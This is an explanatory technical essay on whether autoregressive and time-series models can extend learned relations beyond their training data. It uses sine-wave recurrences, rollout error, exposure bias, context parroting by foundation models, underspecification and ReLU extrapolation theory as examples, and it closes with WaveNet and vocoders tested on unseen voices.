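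Combining two periods was much harder. The task was to add two repeating strings digit by digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum. A three-layer transformer reached 94.7% accuracy on pairs of periods seen in training. Its accuracy fell to 29.8% when both periods had appeared in training but never together, and to 22.6% when at least one period was outside the trained range. Increasing the depth to seven layers helped mainly with new pairs of familiar periods, raising accuracy to 57.2%, compared with 32.7% for pairs with a period outside the range.

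### Adding a trend

Now add a steady rise of 0.1 per step, so that x(t) = sin(πt/6) + 0.1t. The highest reading in the first four cycles is 4.9, and from t = 58 onwards every reading is higher than that. The histories no longer recur. A stored function can never forecast above 4.9, and the original recurrence fails too, by 0.0268t at each step, or about 1.3 at t = 48. There is still an exact linear rule, but it takes four readings:

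x(t+1) = 3.732x(t) − 5.464x(t−1) + 3.732x(t−2) − x(t−3)

Statisticians usually deal with a trend by differencing, which replaces each reading with its change from the one before. The changes in this series stay between −0.4 and 0.6 and repeat every 12 steps. A stored function trained on the changes would forecast them perfectly, and adding them up would recover the rising wave. Differencing turns a series whose mean keeps moving into a stationary one, whose statistical properties, such as the mean, variance and correlations between neighbouring readings, stay the same over time. Later histories therefore come from the same distribution as earlier ones.

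TabPFN-TS uses a count of time steps as a feature but does not difference the series. When Hoo and colleagues gave it 800 points of a linear or exponential trend and had it forecast the next 200, its forecasts stayed within or close to the range of the first 800. They attribute this to its pretraining on millions of synthetic tables, each split at random into examples and questions, so that the answers usually fell within the range of the examples.

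Regression on history does not guarantee success either. Belcak and Wattenhofer tested the GRU and the LSTM, two closely related recurrent networks, on periodic signals and found almost equal errors. When they added trends to the signals, the GRU's error was 0.026 and the LSTM's was 0.366. The trends exposed a difference in the networks' inductive biases.

### How small errors accumulate

A model can have the right relation and still produce a bad long forecast. Suppose noise in the data makes the model estimate the coefficient as 1.74 instead of 1.732. The table compares predictions from the true readings with a rollout that starts from 0 and 0.5.

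| Step | True reading | Predicted from true readings | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.866 | 0.870 | 0.870 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.007 | 1.014 |
| 4 | 0.866 | 0.874 | 0.894 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.542 |
| 6 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.049 |

With true readings as input, the error never exceeds 0.008. The rollout is also a sine wave, but it is slower than the true one. It advances by arccos(1.74/2) = 0.5156 radians per step, while the true wave advances by 0.5236, so it falls another 0.0080 radians behind at each step and has a period of 12.19 steps. After π / 0.0080, or about 390 steps, it is half a cycle behind and peaks where the true wave has a trough.

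The rollout becomes useless as a forecast well before then. The mean squared difference between two sine waves of amplitude one with a phase difference φ is 1 − cos(φ), while a flat forecast of zero has a mean squared error of 0.5. The two errors are equal at φ = π/3, which the rollout reaches after about 131 steps. From there until the lag nears a full cycle, the flat forecast has the lower error, although the rollout looks far more like the real signal.

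Other errors affect the size of the wave. If the weight on x(t−1) were −0.99 instead of −1, the forecast would shrink by about 0.5% a step and lose half its amplitude in 138 steps. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. The Lyapunov time is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7, so over ten Lyapunov times it grows roughly 22,000-fold. Even with the exact law of such a system, no one could forecast it for long from imperfect measurements.

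Yule (1927), in *On a Method of Investigating Periodicities in Disturbed Series*, fitted the sine recurrence to data and measured how far off the estimates were. He imagined boys pelting a pendulum with peas, and simulated this by adding a random disturbance from dice throws at every step. The true period was 10 steps and the true coefficient 1.618. Two stretches of 150 readings gave coefficients of 1.624 and 1.606, which correspond to periods of 10.087 and 9.845. Forecasts of an undisturbed pendulum using these coefficients would be half a cycle out after roughly 580 and 320 steps, respectively. Even the true coefficient would not be enough to forecast the disturbed pendulum that far ahead, because each new pea shifts its phase.

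Belcak and Wattenhofer found that a slightly wrong frequency was also the most common fault in neural networks' forecasts. Esmail, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Autoregressive Sequence Models Forecast Physical Wavefields?*, found the same drift in a transformer trained on simulated earthquake recordings. Over hundreds of steps, its output kept roughly the right frequencies and rate of decay but slipped out of phase. The main remaining failure was an inverted waveform. A training loss that compared only the strength of each frequency could not penalise this, because inverting a wave leaves those strengths unchanged.

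Training the model to predict four tokens at once gave almost all of the improvement, raising the median correlation with the true waveform by 0.042. Forecasts collapsed when the observed signal was shorter than about the interval between the earthquake's faster P wave and its slower S wave. Such a short signal may lack information that the forecast needs, and a more careful rollout can't supply it.

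### Exposure bias

The wrong coefficient of 1.74 causes the same proportional error on every history, including true ones. A neural network may also be less accurate on histories built from its own outputs than on the true histories it trained on, a problem called exposure bias.

*Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting* (2026) measures how different the generated histories become from observed ones by testing how well a simple linear classifier can tell them apart. The classifier's accuracy generally rose with the number of rollout steps, strongly for one set of electricity data and only weakly for weather data. How much exposure bias matters therefore depends on the data as well as on the length of the forecast. The paper also separates the resulting error into three parts: what retraining on generated histories could remove, what the chosen type of model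 cannot represent, and what arises because the model has no information about where its inputs came from.

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) proposed an early remedy. At each training step, the network receives either the true previous token or one that it generated. The choice is random, with true tokens more likely early in training and generated ones more likely later.

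On the sine wave, this method would teach the network to steer back towards the wave in its training data instead of following the recurrence. Suppose the network has generated 0.870 in place of 0.866. From the history (0.5, 0.870), the recurrence gives 1.007, but the training target is still the true reading, 1. Learning to correct in this way makes rollouts more stable on the training wave, but it would not help at twice the amplitude, where steering back towards the old wave is the wrong response.

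*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions. It argues that training on rollouts reduces exposure bias on trajectories inside the training support but does not reduce errors outside it, because neither kind of training includes those states. This assumes that the training rollouts never reach those states. The assumption is reasonable for the sine wave, since the rollout with 1.74 has an amplitude of 1.014 and never comes near 2.

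An evaluator can find out which failure has occurred by giving the model the true history up to the point where its forecast went wrong and asking for a single step. The recurrence with 1.74 would be off by at most 0.008 even at step 390, so its forecast fails because small errors accumulate. The stored function predicts 0.866 instead of 1.732 on the first step of the doubled wave, even with a true history. It has not learned the relation in that regime, so better rollouts cannot fix its forecast.

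### Pretrained time-series models

Since 2023, researchers have trained large networks on many different series so that a single model can forecast a new series from its history alone, without further training. These time-series foundation models include Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai.

*Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models on Noisy Periodic Time Series* (Datta Gupta, 2025) tested several of these models on sums of up to 20 sine waves with added noise. Each model received 512 readings and forecast the next 64. One simple baseline was a linear autoregression like Yule's, a weighted sum of earlier readings, fitted separately to each series. Another picked out the strongest frequencies in the history and continued them. The combined pattern had a median period of 0.1 seconds in one group of series and a billion seconds in the other, where the history often contained less than one full cycle.

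| Method | Median squared error, short periods | Median squared error, very long periods |
|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| Chronos (base) | 2.18 | 14.55 |
| TimesFM | 12.99 | 19.80 |
| Continuing the strongest frequencies | 15.44 | 19.62 |
| Moirai (base) | 21.09 | 27.83 |

The recurrence explains why linear autoregression's performance barely fell. Without noise, each reading of a sum of N sine waves is an exact linear function of the previous 2N readings, so three waves need six, however long the whole pattern takes to repeat. The comparison favours linear autoregression because the test signals are of a kind it can represent. Chronos also beat it on short-period series with many readings per cycle. But Chronos's performance fell sharply when full cycles were missing, which suggests that it had relied on repetition.

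Zhang and Gilpin had noticed that Chronos often forecasts a chaotic system by finding an earlier stretch of the history that resembles the latest one and copying what came next. In *Context parroting* (2025), they turned this method into a program of a few lines. It finds the earlier run of D readings closest to the last D, copies everything that followed, and repeats the copy if the forecast needs to be longer.

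Zhang and Gilpin compared parroting with six pretrained models on 135 simulated chaotic systems, giving each method 512 readings and asking for the next 300, or ten Lyapunov times. Parroting had the lowest forecast error and best reproduced the overall pattern of states that each system visits. It also used about a millionth as much computation as Chronos. The forecasts of several other models soon flattened towards the mean. For TimesFM and Time-MoE, Zhang and Gilpin link this to training on squared error. In the sine wave example, a flat line has a lower squared error on average than a wave once the phase is uncertain enough.

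The results were less one-sided on other data. Parroting had the lowest average error over 50 steps on heart recordings and on coupled electronic circuits, where its error was 0.083 and Chronos's was 0.111. It tied with Moirai on a simulation of coupled oscillators and came third on turbulence, behind Moirai and Time-MoE. Chronos beat parroting when the history was short, apparently by continuing local trends, so it can do more than copy.

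Parroting improves with a longer history because a longer history contains closer matches. Zhang and Gilpin calculate that the distance to the best match shrinks in proportion to L^(−1/d), where L is the length of the history and d is the fractal dimension of the set of states that the system visits. Halving that distance takes four times as much history when d is 2 and sixteen times as much when d is 4. Forecast error followed the same pattern. An earlier study had found a similar power law in language models that forecast dynamical systems, and copying may explain it.

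The parroting program would perfectly continue the sine wave with twice the amplitude, or the one with a period of 5, if given two full cycles, because it would find the matching stretch one cycle earlier and copy what followed. A pretrained model that forecasts these waves correctly may also be copying, even if it never saw such waves in training. Copying fails on the rising wave because each reading from one cycle earlier is 1.2 too low, and the gap widens by another 1.2 with every further cycle. Zhang and Gilpin note that parroting assumes a stationary series, while some newer foundation models can follow a simple drift in the baseline.

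*Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) likewise reports that foundation models do well over short ranges but struggle to beat simple baselines over long ones. Given these results, a low forecast error is weak evidence that a model has learned the law behind a series, unless copying gives a higher error. Zhang and Gilpin recommend tests that a model cannot pass by copying, such as inferring a quantity that the history does not show directly, or forecasting a system after a parameter change has altered its behaviour.

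## Extending a relation to a new regime

After a system's parameters change, its future may no longer resemble its past, so a model can forecast it only by applying what it learned in one regime to another. For the hypothetical piano model, extending a relation to a new regime could take several forms:

- A parameter lies outside the trained range. The user asks for the C at 2,093 hertz when the highest training note is at 988 hertz.
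- The input is longer or deeper than any in training. No recording has more than three keys sounding at once, and the user asks for a chord of five.
- Known parts appear in a new combination. The recordings include soft notes and very short notes, but no note that is both.
- The relation is of a new kind. The user asks for a violin, whose bow keeps driving the string, while a piano hammer strikes it once.

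Which of these applies can depend on how the polynomial is described. A degree-nine polynomial has one more term than any degree-eight polynomial, so it counts as longer. But a degree-eight polynomial can also be described as a degree-nine polynomial whose last coefficient is zero, in which case the new polynomial has a parameter outside the trained range.

### Learning how tasks differ

*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) starts with a cannon that has been test-fired at speeds between 30 and 60 but needs a speed of 65 to hit its target. At 45 degrees and without air resistance, a ball fired at 60 metres a second travels 367 metres, and one fired at 65 travels 431. The predictions of a network that maps speed directly to the shot tend to level off beyond the speeds in its data. If the network treated 65 like 60, its prediction would be 64 metres short.

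The Relational Task Extrapolator (RTE) instead takes the known shot at 60 as an anchor and applies a learned change of +5. The training data include both that shot and changes of +5, such as from 50 to 55, so only the combination is new. The effect of the change still depends on the starting value. Going from 55 to 60 adds 59 metres and going from 60 to 65 adds 64, so a network that repeated the last increase would fall 5 metres short.

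RTE trains a network on pairs of known tasks. The network receives the output of the first task, called the anchor, and a description of how the second task differs, called the change, and learns to predict the second task's output. At test time, RTE uses a few examples from a new task to find a suitable anchor and change. If the tasks vary continuously, it represents each one as a point in space, picks the nearest training task as the anchor and uses the difference between the two points as the change. If the tasks consist of discrete parts, it tries many pairs of anchor and change and keeps the pair that best reproduces the examples.

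The table gives some of the results, as mean squared errors or as percentages of correct answers.

| Trained on | Tested on | Direct prediction | RTE | Network given the correct parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratics ax² + bx + c, a from 0.5 to 2.5 | a from 2.5 to 3.5 | 120,000 | 733 | 1,140 |
| Sine wave on a slope of 0.1 to 0.3 | Slope of 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.051 | 0.055 |
| Polynomials up to degree 8 | Degree 9 | 0.575 | 0.371 | 0.050 |
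| Parity of 2 to 5 hidden bits | Parity of 6 hidden bits | 52.9% | 66.1% | 100% |
| Some pairings of polynomial, sine and tanh | Other pairings | 0.389 | 0.287 | 0.112 |
| Some pairs of 33 text operations | Other pairs | 19.8% | 45.3% | 76.0% |

RTE did best with parameters outside the trained range. Across five families of functions, it reduced the error by between a third and more than 99%. Its errors still grew with distance from that range. On cubics, its error rose from 1.53 just outside the range to 32 in the most distant region, while the error of direct prediction rose from 2.86 to 109.

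In the parity task, a language model sees rows of eight bits and must report whether an odd number of certain hidden positions contain a 1. The parity of six bits follows from the parity of five, since the sixth bit either flips the answer or leaves it unchanged. Direct prediction scored near the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned almost nothing about six bits. RTE's 66% is closer to guessing than to the 100% the model achieves when given the correct five-bit task and the extra position, although Ousherovitch and Wang describe RTE's result as perfect recovery of the structure.

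The text operations include removing the vowels from a word and interlacing a word with its own reverse. Interlacing "cat" with its reverse gives "ctaatc", and removing the vowels then gives "cttc". A language model that reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over 16 attempts got 30.2% of the unseen pairs right, compared with 45.3% for RTE.

RTE also relies on information that the other methods lack. For tasks made of discrete parts, its training data labeled which tasks extended or combined which others. When the researchers supplied only a quarter of these labels for the text operations, accuracy fell to 41.7%. The method assumes that the training data contain both a usable anchor and the required change, and Ousherovitch and Wang acknowledge that it cannot solve a task with "a completely alien mechanism". In the piano example, RTE could help with higher notes and larger chords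 but not with the violin, because no two piano recordings differ by the effect of a bow.

### Why data alone cannot settle the answer

Suppose a model learns from inputs between −1 and 1, and consider two functions:

- f(x) = x² everywhere
- g(x) = x² between −1 and 1, and 2|x| − 1 outside

The functions f(x) = x² and g, which equals x² on the training range [−1, 1] and 2|x| − 1 outside it, agree at every training point and have the same slope at the range's endpoints. At x = 3, however, f gives 9 and g gives 5. Even unlimited, noiseless data from the training range could not distinguish them. Requiring a smoother function would not help either. Adding e^(−1/(|x|−1)) to x² outside the range gives a function with continuous derivatives of every order that still differs from x² at every point outside the range.

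Restricting the candidates to polynomials helps, because a polynomial's values between −1 and 1 determine it everywhere, which leaves only f. But that restriction does not come from the data, and it would lead to the wrong answer if the true relation were g.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem for ordinary words in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is "grue" if someone examines it before, say, 1 January 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined in 2100.

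"Grue" means green for things examined before 2100 and blue for everything else, and "bleen" swaps the two colours. Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to reject it, because which words need a date depends on the vocabulary one starts with. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue for things examined before 2100 and bleen for everything else. Goodman's own solution was that people rightly prefer words they have used in past predictions, which he called entrenched.

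Which continuation is simpler depends on the network's building blocks, much as it depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. The function 2|x| − 1 needs two ReLU units, one for each side of zero. A ReLU network would need infinitely many units to represent x² exactly, because it can only compute piecewise linear functions. A network whose units square their input needs just one unit for x².

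David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) shows that, averaged over all possible relations, every learning method is equally accurate on inputs missing from its training data. Suppose a relation assigns 0 or 1 to each input, and four inputs are missing. There are 16 ways to fill them in, all consistent with the data. Each missing input is 0 in eight of these and 1 in the other eight, so any prediction for it is right in half of them. Every method therefore averages two correct predictions out of four, which is no better than guessing.

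This average gives equal weight to every relation, and most relations have no pattern, so some methods can still work better than others in practice. But the theorem does imply that a method can beat guessing on unseen inputs only if its inductive bias suits the relation. In physics, part of that bias is symmetry. *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation* (2020) points out that laws discovered on Earth can predict events in distant galaxies because they stay the same under shifts in space and time. Assuming symmetry under shifts in time rules out grue-like laws that change on a certain date, which no observation made before that date could do.

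### Equal test scores, different rules

Whether a model learns f or g can vary between training runs, which makes the difference matter more. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with equally good held-out performance. Small choices, such as the random seed that sets the initial weights, can then determine how the model behaves on data unlike the training data.

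The simplest example is an epidemic. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, each infected person infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days on average, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the rate is 0.2 a day. With β = 1.2 and D = 1, it is also 0.2, so the early case counts are practically the same. The share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD. This comes to about 30% of the population in the first epidemic and 1.5% in the second.

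D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early cases and found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which fitting started. The equations were correct, since they had also generated the data. Knowing the form of a relation is therefore not enough to extend it to a new regime if the training data don't determine its parameters.

Real data gave a similar result. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Some variants usually occur together, and each model used a different selection of variants to represent these groups. All 1,000 models did about equally well on the mostly British population used to build them. Their performance on other people varied far more and was only weakly related to their performance on the British test set (rank correlation 0.135).

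In an underspecified problem, a model with the right rule would score just as well as one with a wrong rule, so training favors neither. The photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand are a different case. A model that relied on the ground scored higher on the original data than one that relied on the animal's shape, so training favored the wrong feature.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules gave the same answer for every training string: "there are as many opening brackets as closing ones" and "the brackets are properly nested". The rules gave different answers for the test strings, so the test could show which rule each model followed. For example, "())(" has two brackets of each kind, but it isn't properly nested because there is no open bracket for the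 third one to close.

All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the familiar kind. On the new strings, most models either counted brackets or checked their nesting. A small third group used only the first bracket, a shortcut these models did not use on familiar strings. One-layer models never learned nesting, while two- and three-layer models could learn either main rule, depending on their settings and random seed. Weight decay, a common way to favour simpler models by penalising large weights, pushed two-layer models towards nesting but three-layer models towards counting.

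Li and colleagues found the same split in 79 autoregressive models that turned statements into questions. In "the cat can sleep near the dog that has eaten", the first auxiliary verb is also the main one, so moving either to the front gives the same question. In "the cat that has eaten can sleep", moving the main auxiliary gives "can the cat that has eaten sleep?", while moving the first gives "has the cat that eaten can sleep?" The models had perfect accuracy on sentences of the first kind, but on the second kind some moved the main auxiliary and others moved the first.

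These results limit the use of the linear relationship Miller and colleagues found between original and shifted accuracy, because it can't predict which rule a model has learned when all the models have the same original accuracy. Li and colleagues found some evidence of the learned rule inside the models. If a bracket model's attention tracked the nesting in familiar strings, the model usually applied the nesting rule to new strings.

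*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) simulates variation between seeds for medical imaging and concludes that it raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

### ReLU networks continue in straight lines

For some networks, mathematicians can work out which continuation the inductive bias favours. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a theorem about ReLU networks with two layers. Let v be any direction from the origin, and follow the network's output f at the point tv as t grows. For any further step h,

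f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → βᵥ × h

The slope βᵥ depends on the training data and the direction. The network's actual slope approaches it at a rate of 1/t. The proof assumes squared loss and an infinitely wide network that learns in infinitely small steps.

Ziyin and colleagues had already shown that a ReLU network's output must eventually follow a straight line, and this theorem adds how quickly it does so. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, Xu and colleagues found that the output became almost perfectly linear as soon as the input left the training range.

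Suppose a network fits y = x² perfectly on training inputs between −1 and 1, then continues past x = 1 in a straight line with the slope the curve has there, which is 2. It then predicts 2x − 1, the same as the function g above. At x = 2 it gives 3 instead of 4, and at x = 10 it gives 19 instead of 100. Training between −10 and 10 only makes the error start farther out. The continuation becomes 20x − 100, which gives 300 instead of 400 at x = 20. In both cases, the prediction at twice the largest training input is 75% of the true value. A line with a different slope would also fail for large enough x, because x² outgrows every straight line.

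Xu and colleagues also proved that if the relation is linear and the training inputs cover every direction from the origin, such a network's output converges to the relation everywhere as the data increase. It can even be enough to train on one input along each of d perpendicular directions and the negative of each input.

The 12-step sine wave from the previous section meets this condition. Its recurrence is a linear function of two readings, and its histories include (0, 0.5), (0.5, 0), (0, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0). According to the theorem, the idealised network would learn the recurrence exactly from this one wave and could continue a wave of twice the amplitude, where the stored function fails.

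Regression on history can also make a curved relation linear. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on obey

y(t+1) = 3y(t) − 3y(t−1) + y(t−2)

which gives 48 − 27 + 4 = 25 for the next one. But squares are never negative, so their histories leave most directions uncovered and the theorem gives no guarantee. In experiments with linear relations, Xu and colleagues found much larger errors when they restricted some inputs to one sign or held one input fixed.

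Networks with other units are biased toward other functions. A two-layer network whose units square their input extended a quadratic function well, but a four-layer one did not, because stacking the units produces higher powers. Networks with tanh units extended the tanh function if the training range was wide enough, but they did not extend the other functions tested.

Programmers can also build the nonlinear part of a relation into a network and leave only a linear part to learn. For example, the length of the shortest route to a town can be calculated by adding the shortest distance to each neighbouring town to the length of the road from there, then taking the smallest sum. A network with the minimum built in has to learn only the addition. In tests by Xu and colleagues, such networks found shortest routes on larger maps and with longer roads than those in training. Networks that summed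 over the neighbours instead did much worse.

They had similar success with bodies moving under gravity by supplying each pair's mass and distance in the combination that appears in Newton's law. This added no information, but the network no longer had to learn how the force depends on distance. In the earlier 1/r² experiment, the network received the distance itself, had to learn that dependence, and failed at new distances.

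Choosing the right building blocks requires knowing something about the relation in advance. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) reports that models extended polynomials much better when the method suited the form of the target function. A similar approach helped a sequence model predict the motion of thrown objects and the results of elastic collisions under conditions absent from its training data.

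### What physical laws have that networks lack

The equation y″ = −ω²y, in which y″ is the acceleration, describes an oscillating spring at every amplitude and at all times. Dakhmouche and Gorji argue that physical laws apply widely because one such equation allows many kinds of behaviour. The Navier–Stokes equations, for example, cover both smooth and turbulent flow, while a neural network trained only on smooth flow predicts turbulence badly. Dakhmouche and Gorji also prove that tanh and sigmoid networks level off exponentially fast outside the data, so such networks could follow few relations far beyond it.

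One proposed remedy combines subnetworks of different depths, so that the parts of the model follow different equations. On a sine wave, this reduced the error outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082. On a quadratic, the error fell only from 0.218 to 0.149, and on the tanh function it rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076. An ordinary network of sigmoid units already suits tanh, which is a stretched and shifted sigmoid. On electricity data, the improvement was 23% over the shortest range and 1% over the longest.

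Dakhmouche and Gorji also prove that models without enough variety must miss some functions that fit the data. The proof requires every part of a model to obey the same linear differential equation, which is not true of ordinary neural networks, so their case against networks rests on the flattening and on these small experiments.

### Noise that reveals what lies outside

Random variation in the data can sometimes carry information about a new regime. Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, distinguish two places where noise can enter a relation:

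- Y = f(X) + ε, where the noise ε comes after the function
- Y = f(X + η), where the noise η comes before it

Suppose f(x) = x², the largest training input is 1, and the noise η is uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5. If η is added to the input before f is applied, the outputs at X = 1 range from 0.25 to 2.25. Given the distribution of η and the fact that f is increasing, one can conclude that f(1.5) = 2.25, although no training input was above 1. If η is instead added to the output of f, the outputs at X = 1 scatter around 1 and provide no information about f(1.5).

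Cen and colleagues apply this idea to language models by inserting synonyms at random places in the history, both in training and when the model generates text. To measure the effect, they ask how far the predictions of two models of the same type can differ on a new history if the models agree on every training history. They call the type "extrapolable" if the predictions can't differ at all. Polynomials are extrapolable from the range −1 to 1, but smooth functions in general are not.

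They prove that random changes to the history preserve this property under certain conditions and can also create it. To create it, the changes must turn every new history into the same mixture of altered histories as some training history. The models then agree on the new history because they treat it as the training history. Their prediction is correct only if the two histories have the same continuation. A model that treated "7 + 6 =" like "7 + 5 =" would give a consistent but wrong answer.

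Their simulation has a related weakness. They drew each word's next-word probabilities independently at random, then measured the error on words absent from training. The training data contained no information about those probabilities, so the lower error with altered histories comes from safer guesses, not from extending a learned relation. On real text, one small model's score for similarity to human writing rose from 0.44 to 0.56 on web pages, but only from 0.11 to 0.13 on stories, and the latter increase may be chance.

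### The argument that neural networks only interpolate

Many people conclude from failures like the one on y = x² that neural networks can only interpolate. *How I’m thinking about GPT-N*, a forum post prompted by GPT-3, defends this view at length. Together with later versions, the argument runs as follows:

1. A network fits a flexible function to its training points, and these constrain it only in the region they cover.
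2. More data or more parameters enlarge that region but never lead the network to the rule behind the data.
3. Many different functions fit any set of data, so training is unlikely to find the true one.
4. A language model is a network of this kind, and what looks like invention is a blend of items from an enormous training set.
5. Language models therefore cannot extend a relation beyond their training data or discover new scientific theories.

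Training points do affect a network's output far from them, because the same parameters produce all of its outputs. The theorem of Xu and colleagues describes this effect, which produces wrong predictions for x² and correct ones for a linear relation. Universal approximation, which defenders of neural networks often cite instead, is a weak reply. It is the result that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but the standard theorem covers only a bounded range of inputs. It also guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

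A stronger reply is that a network can learn a procedure for extrapolating. For example, a function from histories to predictions could take 1, 4, 9, 16, compute that the differences grow by 2 each time, and return 25. A network trained on many kinds of sequence could learn this function, and 25 might then be a routine answer for it even though the value is new to the sequence. However, the procedure is also learned from a limited range of examples. TabPFN-TS, for example, trained on millions of synthetic tables but did not continue rising trends far beyond the range of the history.

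A two-layer network with squaring units extended a quadratic beyond its training data, so the claim that no network will ever discover the rule y = x² is false as stated. One could object that the researchers chose those units because they knew the answer. But a network can also acquire useful biases from earlier training, which then affect how it handles later data. Experiments are needed to determine how far such biases reach, and more training data can change them as well as enlarge the region they cover.

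The post uses the statistician Leo Breiman's term "the Rashomon effect" for the existence of many equally good functions. One commenter replied that infinitely many functions also fit the training data but fail on held-out data, yet trained networks reliably avoid those. Training clearly favours some functions over others. But the bracket models show that this preference need not lead to the intended rule. The post gives another example from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Small networks failed to learn it from over a million examples, although they had enough parameters to represent the rules exactly. The post also acknowledges exceptions, mainly in arithmetic, where networks do find an exact rule.

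Whether language models only blend their training data depends on what counts as blending. If it means taking weighted averages of training examples, the claim is false, because almost every new input in high dimensions lies outside the convex hull of the training data. If models instead blend within a learned representation, this may not limit them much. For example, RTE blends a known task with a known change, and the result lies outside the trained range.

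Some programmers who use language models every day find that the models can combine known ideas in new ways but fail abruptly on problems unlike anything in the training data. This pattern may well be real, but if "inside the training distribution" covers every possible combination of everything in the training text, it is hard to say what lies outside, and people can explain any failure afterwards by saying the problem was outside. The post's evidence about scientific ability is also out of date. It includes GPT-3's score of 35% on multiple-choice questions about conceptual physics, where guessing gives 25%.

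The argument becomes testable if its defenders name the regime in advance. In the parity task, for example, they would predict that a model trained on two to five hidden bits will do no better than chance on six. With direct prediction, such a model scored 52.9%, close to chance, but the same kind of model did better when it could build on a five-bit task.

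## Autoregressive models of sound

Pitch and duration are numbers, so an experimenter can train a model of sound on one range of either and test it on another. Newer designs have since replaced WaveNet, an autoregressive audio model from 2016.

### How WaveNet predicts a reading

Digital audio usually stores each amplitude reading as one of 65,536 values. To get from there to WaveNet's 256 levels, van den Oord and colleagues used a standard formula from telephony. For a reading x between −1 and 1, they computed

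f(x) = sign(x) × ln(1 + 255|x|) / ln(256)

and rounded the result to one of 256 evenly spaced levels. The logarithm gives quiet sounds finer steps. Amplitudes up to 1% of the maximum take up about 29 of the 128 positive levels, whereas rounding x directly would leave them about one.

The network predicts the next level with a stack of convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every point of a signal. They are causal, meaning that they use no later readings. Each layer combines the value at one time with the value d steps earlier, where d is the layer's dilation. If d were 1 throughout, 30 layers would cover only 31 readings. WaveNet instead doubles d from layer to layer, from 1 to 512, then starts again at 1. The dilations in each block of ten layers add up to 1,023, so three blocks cover

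3 × 1,023 + 1 = 3,070 readings

or 192 milliseconds at 16,000 readings a second. Engineers call this stretch the receptive field, and it is WaveNet's context window. One more layer in each block would roughly double it.

Extra information h, such as the speaker or the text, enters at every layer:

z = tanh(W₁ ∗ x + V₁h) × σ(W₂ ∗ x + V₂h)

Here x is the layer's input, ∗ is convolution, and W and V are learned weights. The tanh term carries the signal, and the σ term, which lies between 0 and 1, controls how much of it passes. When h selects one of 109 speakers, it has 109 entries, with a 1 for the chosen speaker and zeros elsewhere, so V₁h is that speaker's learned column of V₁. For text, h changes over time with the speech sounds required. The speaker encoding cannot represent a 110th speaker, because training has not produced a column for one.

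### How far WaveNet's history reached

When van den Oord and colleagues specified only the speaker, WaveNet produced invented words with realistic intonation. Its 300-millisecond window was too short to keep a sentence coherent. When WaveNet was also given text, its speech sounded natural, but it sometimes stressed the wrong word because pitch patterns run longer than this version's 240-millisecond window. Using a separate model to supply the pitch fixed the problem. That model took only 200 steps a second, so it could learn longer patterns. Listeners rated the combined system's English 4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.86 for the best older system and 4.55 for real recordings.

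A longer receptive field improved the music, but even with one of several seconds, the genre, instruments, volume and sound quality changed from one second to the next. A model may therefore fail to use all the history in its receptive field. These were tests of forecasting, since the speech and music were of the same kinds as the training data.

### Vocoders and unseen voices

A vocoder turns acoustic features into sound. The features are often a spectrogram, which records how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. In *Towards achieving robust universal neural vocoding*, Lorenzo-Trueba, Drugman and colleagues (2018) trained an autoregressive vocoder on 74 speakers of 17 languages, without giving it the speaker's identity. Listeners rated its output for naturalness. The table gives the ratings as a percentage of those for the original recordings.

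| Test recordings | Relative rating |
|---|---|
| New sentences from training speakers | 98.5% |
| Unseen speakers of English or Japanese | 98% |
| Unseen audiobook reader | 98% |
| Breathy voices | 91.6% |
| Background noise | 79.4% |
| Amharic, Swahili and Wolof, all unseen languages | 78.1% |
| Singing | 72.0% |
| Shouts, grunts and other vocal sounds | 64.9% |
| Background noise and echo | 57.8% |

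Recordings in unseen languages scored about 20 points below those of unseen English speakers, but they also had echo or background noise. Noisy English recordings scored about the same as the unseen languages, so the change of language seems to have lowered the score little. Clean recordings of an unseen language would have tested this directly. The singing result also averages very different cases, since clean singing scored 94.5% while rock and pop styles with distorted voices scored 39.3%.

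All the training recordings came from studios, so noise and echo were a new regime, and the vocoder turned them into distortion. The unseen voices were new inputs, but fairly easy ones, because each spectrogram came from the real recording and already specified the words, the pitch and much of the character of the voice. The vocoder had to fill in the waveform, a task that differs little between speakers.

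Variety in the training data generally helped more than quantity. A vocoder trained on 35,000 sentences from seven people did better on unseen English speakers than one trained on 52,000 sentences from three. But the three-speaker vocoder did better on the audiobook reader, whose voice was statistically closer to the three speakers than to the seven.

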